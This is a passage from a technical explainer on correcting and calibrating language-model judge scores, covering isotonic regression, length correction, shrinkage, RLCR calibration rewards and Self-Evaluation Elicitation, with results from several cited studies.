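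These maps can raise scores as well as lower them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a panel of language models that graded other models' diagnoses more strictly than medical experts did. Isotonic regression, fitted mainly on 300 expert scores, removed the average difference between the panel's scores and the experts'. It also shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%, so a developer relying on the raw scores would have overestimated how much the models differed.

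### How many ratings a map needs

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that straight-line corrections were unreliable when fitted on fewer than about 40 human-rated items, and that putting the rated items into the judge's prompt as examples worked better. Examples can also change the order of the drafts, because they are already in the prompt when the judge scores them.

Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so it is hard to overfit. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found it the most robust default among the methods it compared. Isotonic regression overfitted the sample when the scores took only a few distinct values, which is common with language-model judges.

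More flexible corrections need more data. Morandi simulated a biased judge by distorting GPT-4's scores on a five-point scale, using the original scores in place of human ratings, then compared a straight line with a small neural network as ways to correct the distortion. Both removed nearly all of the average bias of 0.71 points. With 100 rated examples, their errors on single items were about the same. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.32 points and the line's was 0.36. The simulated distortion was curved, so a line couldn't fully correct it with any number of examples, and the comparison therefore favoured the network once it had enough data.

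If the slope of the line is close to zero, replies with high scores are hardly better than replies with low ones, and the corrected scores will all be close to the average. Morandi suggests that when the slope is below about 0.3, the developer should stop correcting the scores and look at the judge's instructions.

### Maps that also use the type of prompt or the length

Separate maps for different topics can fix errors that cancel out when topics are pooled. They don't change which draft ranks first, because all the drafts for a message share a topic, but they do change which messages get a reply if the chatbot replies only when a score is above a threshold.

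A rare topic may have only a few ratings. For such cases, Morandi describes partial pooling, which fits a line for each group but pulls it towards the average line, more strongly when the group has little data. Another way to group the ratings is by user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) adjusts predicted satisfaction to a user's own average, or to the user's whole range of past ratings. This helps with users who rate everything harshly. Both adjustments preserve the order of the predictions, so they can't correct a wrong guess about which reply the user would prefer.

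Correcting for length can change the ranking because length varies between drafts. Suppose human ratings show that a judge adds half a point for every 100 words. After correction, a 400-word draft drops from 8.5 to 6.5 and a 100-word draft drops from 7.5 to 7.0, so the shorter draft ranks higher.

To fit such a map, the developer needs ratings of short and long replies at each level of score. Some of these should be replies to the same prompt, because otherwise the map may reflect which questions the chatbot answers well rather than how length affects ratings. If a chatbot gives long, good answers to cooking questions and short, bad answers to tax questions, length will seem to be a sign of quality. The map would then score the longer draft higher for every question, including those for which people prefer the shorter one.

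### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested both kinds of map in Causal Judge Evaluation, a method for comparing whole chatbots. They had five systems each answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Four were ordinary versions of Llama, two of them identical except for the random seed, and the fifth had instructions to be unhelpful. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored every reply. The reference scores came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much. The experiment therefore tests whether a cheap model's scores can replace an expensive model's, not whether they can replace people's.

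The researchers fitted the maps on samples of between 5% and 100% of the reference scores for one system and applied them to all five. One map was plain isotonic regression. The other first combined the score and the reply's length into a single index, using a smooth curve, and then ran isotonic regression on the index. These are the averages over all sample sizes:

| Scores | Pairs of systems in the right order | Typical error in a system's average, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
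|---|---|---|
| Raw | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Isotonic regression | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Isotonic regression with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

Even the plain map can change how systems rank, because it changes their average scores. In the earlier table, a system with replies scored 6 and 10 has the same average as a system with two replies scored 8. After isotonic regression, the first averages 52.5% and the second 60%.

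The 95% confidence intervals calculated from raw scores never contained the right value, because more data only narrowed them around the wrong one. After correction, and with an allowance for uncertainty in the correction map, about 95% of the intervals contained the right value. With reference scores for only 5% of the replies, the method put 99% of the pairs in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything.

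The map had been fitted to helpful replies, and it overestimated the unhelpful system's replies by 0.31 on average. For the other systems, the average error was close to zero. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting 50 to 200 new reference scores for each system and checking whether the average error is still zero. If it isn't, the developer should refit the map or stop quoting absolute scores for that system.

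Self-evaluation can cause the same failure. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the corrected scores were still 0.065 too high. If a developer fits the correction on other models' replies and then applies it to a chatbot's scores for its own drafts, the corrected scores could still be inflated by self-preference.

A change in the mix of replies can make a map inaccurate, even if the judge behaves as before. Upgrading the chatbot can cause such a change. In a separate test on pairs of replies, the first reply was better about half the time. When the researchers fitted the map on a sample in which it was better only 30% of the time, their estimates were 14 percentage points too low.

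### Whether these maps help choose a reply

Landesberg later applied the same maps to the best-of-four task, with five judges and about 500 prompts. Isotonic regression raised the overall correlation with the reference scores by 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, lowering it by 0.3 percentage points.

Adding length raised recovery by 2.6 points, but the share of pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg attributes the fall to length breaking many ties without reliably favouring the better reply. The fall may overstate the harm, because the measure leaves out ties. Breaking them adds difficult pairs to the count, and even a map that ordered those pairs slightly better than chance would lower the average. Either way, a gain of 2.6 points is small given the extra ratings.

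### Shrinking scores towards the prompt's average

Shrinkage reduces the winner's curse by moving every score part of the way towards the average for the prompt:

shrunk score = m + k × (s − m)

Here m is the average score of the candidates and k is a number between 0 and 1. If quality and noise vary equally, k should be about 0.5. The birdwatching scores of 8, 8, 7 and 9 then become 8, 8, 7.5 and 8.5. Reply D still ranks first, because halving each score's distance from the average doesn't change the order.

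To estimate k, the developer subtracts each prompt's average from its scores and from its human ratings, then fits a line that predicts the rating differences from the score differences. Landesberg's figures for GPT-5 imply a k of about 0.4. If GPT-5 scored one draft 10 points above the average for its prompt, the reference score was typically only 4 points above. Shrinkage doesn't remove general inflation because m is inflated too. The developer still has to correct the average.

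Unequal shrinkage can change which draft ranks first. Suppose the average score is 8, an ordinary draft scores 8.5 and an unusual one scores 9. If the judge is reliable on ordinary drafts (k = 0.8) and erratic on unusual ones (k = 0.3), the scores become 8.4 and 8.3. This works much like a penalty for uncertainty, and it also puts interesting drafts at a disadvantage.

### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

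Training can improve a judge's order because it changes what the model notices in a reply. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts a Brier score:

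reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Here is what different statements earn when the answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | **0.36** |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

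The truthful statement earns the most. If p is the real chance of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and c would not be proper, because a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest average reward by setting q to 100%.

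The first term, p², grows with the chance of being right, so the model also gains by giving its best answer. Some proper rules don't ensure this. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0. The model could then learn to give wrong answers and state 0% confidence in them.

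Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Expected calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). AUROC rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.69. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other sets of questions, where the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

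RLCR training was less essential for ranking alone. After ordinary training, the probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on the original kind of question, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, although it was badly calibrated. On the other six sets, its AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.68 for RLCR.

The researchers also tried best-of-N selection by stated confidence. Accuracy rose as the model generated more answers, but a confidence-weighted vote among the answers was more accurate. A chatbot can't easily use this voting method, because two good replies about birdwatching don't share a final answer that software can count.

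### Self-Evaluation Elicitation

RLCR needs an answer key. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, replaced the key with a judge, GPT-5.4, so that they could train on open-ended requests. Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, teaches a model to predict the scores that the judge will give its reply. It alternates between two phases:

1. The model writes eight replies to each prompt and ends each one with five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the reply on the same scales without seeing the model's scores. The reward is 70% quality (the judge's average for the first three scores) and 30% agreement between the two sets of scores. A reply with missing or malformed scores gets −1.
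2. The software takes saved replies and replaces the model's scores with the judge's. It then trains the model to produce those scores, ignoring its errors on every other token. It picks replies evenly from the whole range of scores, so that the model also learns what a 1 or a 9 looks like.

If e is the average gap between the two sets of scores, agreement is (1 − e/9)². One of the paper's examples asks what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The original model wrongly said that the magazine sits behind the trigger:

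| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's own scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Judge | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Trained model's own scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Judge | 8 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The average gap is 3.4 points for the original model and 0.8 for the trained one, so agreement rises from 0.39 to 0.83. But both models gave themselves 8 for the first three qualities, and most of the improvement came from a better answer. A second example is better evidence of self-knowledge. The trained model gave a mediocre reply about a crashing program and scored it 5 for both helpfulness and correctness, close to the judge's 5 and 4. The judge gave the original model's reply 2 for both, while the model gave it 8.

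Zhang and colleagues call their agreement measure "calibration", although it measures how close individual scores are. These are the results for Qwen3-4B before and after training, with GPT-5.4 and two judges that had no part in the training:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
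| WildBench 2 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

An agreement of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of roughly 2.6 points, and 0.61 to roughly 2 points, so the trained model's predictions were still fairly rough. A comparison model that completed only the first phase, with about 5,000 prompts, improved less on all three benchmarks. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-8B.

The main training set had 160 prompts. The model went through them 15 times and wrote eight replies to each prompt on every pass, so the judge had to score up to 19,200 replies. At 30 seconds per reply, one person would need 160 hours to score that many.

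Training on the score tokens alone was meant to leave the replies unchanged. But in a version without the first phase's updates, the average quality score that GPT-5.4, the judge, gave the Arena-Hard replies fell from 0.57 to 0.47. The judge still preferred the new replies 47% of the time when comparing them directly with the original model's, so the damage may have been small. Because the same weights produce the scores and the text, developers who train either one should check whether the other has changed.

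The agreement reward is also not a proper scoring rule for predicting an average. Suppose the model is predicting a single score, and the judge is equally likely to give a 2 or an 8. Predicting 5, the average, earns 0.44 on average, while predicting 8 earns 0.56. The model therefore learns to predict one of the two scores, but a chatbot choosing between drafts would do better with the average.

The most important limit is that both rewards depend on GPT-5.4's ratings. If GPT-5.4 overrates flattery, the quality reward trains the model to flatter, and the agreement reward trains it to score the flattery highly. The two other judges protect somewhat against one model's quirks, but not against errors that all three share. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement between language models, not agreement with people. Human ratings were used only indirectly, when the judge's prompt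 included replies that people had already scored.

They also suggest that a model could use its scores to choose among its own drafts, but leave that for later work. Better agreement doesn't guarantee better choices, because the improvement may come from differences between requests rather than between drafts for the same request.

### Training on human ratings

The LaMDA and *Viola* teams both trained their rankers on human ratings of replies, which is closer to what a chatbot needs. Only the *Viola* team measured the effect of the ranking in isolation.

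*Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?* (2026) applies a similar idea to search. It trains a language model to rank passages and then rate the ranking, either with one number or with a yes or no for each passage. The training targets come from relevance labels for the passages, not from another model's rating of the ranking. But the passages are existing texts, so the model never scores its own writing.

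A developer could combine these approaches by using people's ratings as the targets in the second phase of Self-Evaluation Elicitation. With four drafts for each of 100 prompts and three raters per draft, the ratings would take about 10 hours at 30 seconds each. Several drafts per prompt would let the model learn what separates a good draft from a weaker one. The developer could measure recovery on new prompts before and after training. It is unknown whether 400 rated drafts would be enough, since Zhang and colleagues used up to that many in each of their 15 rounds.
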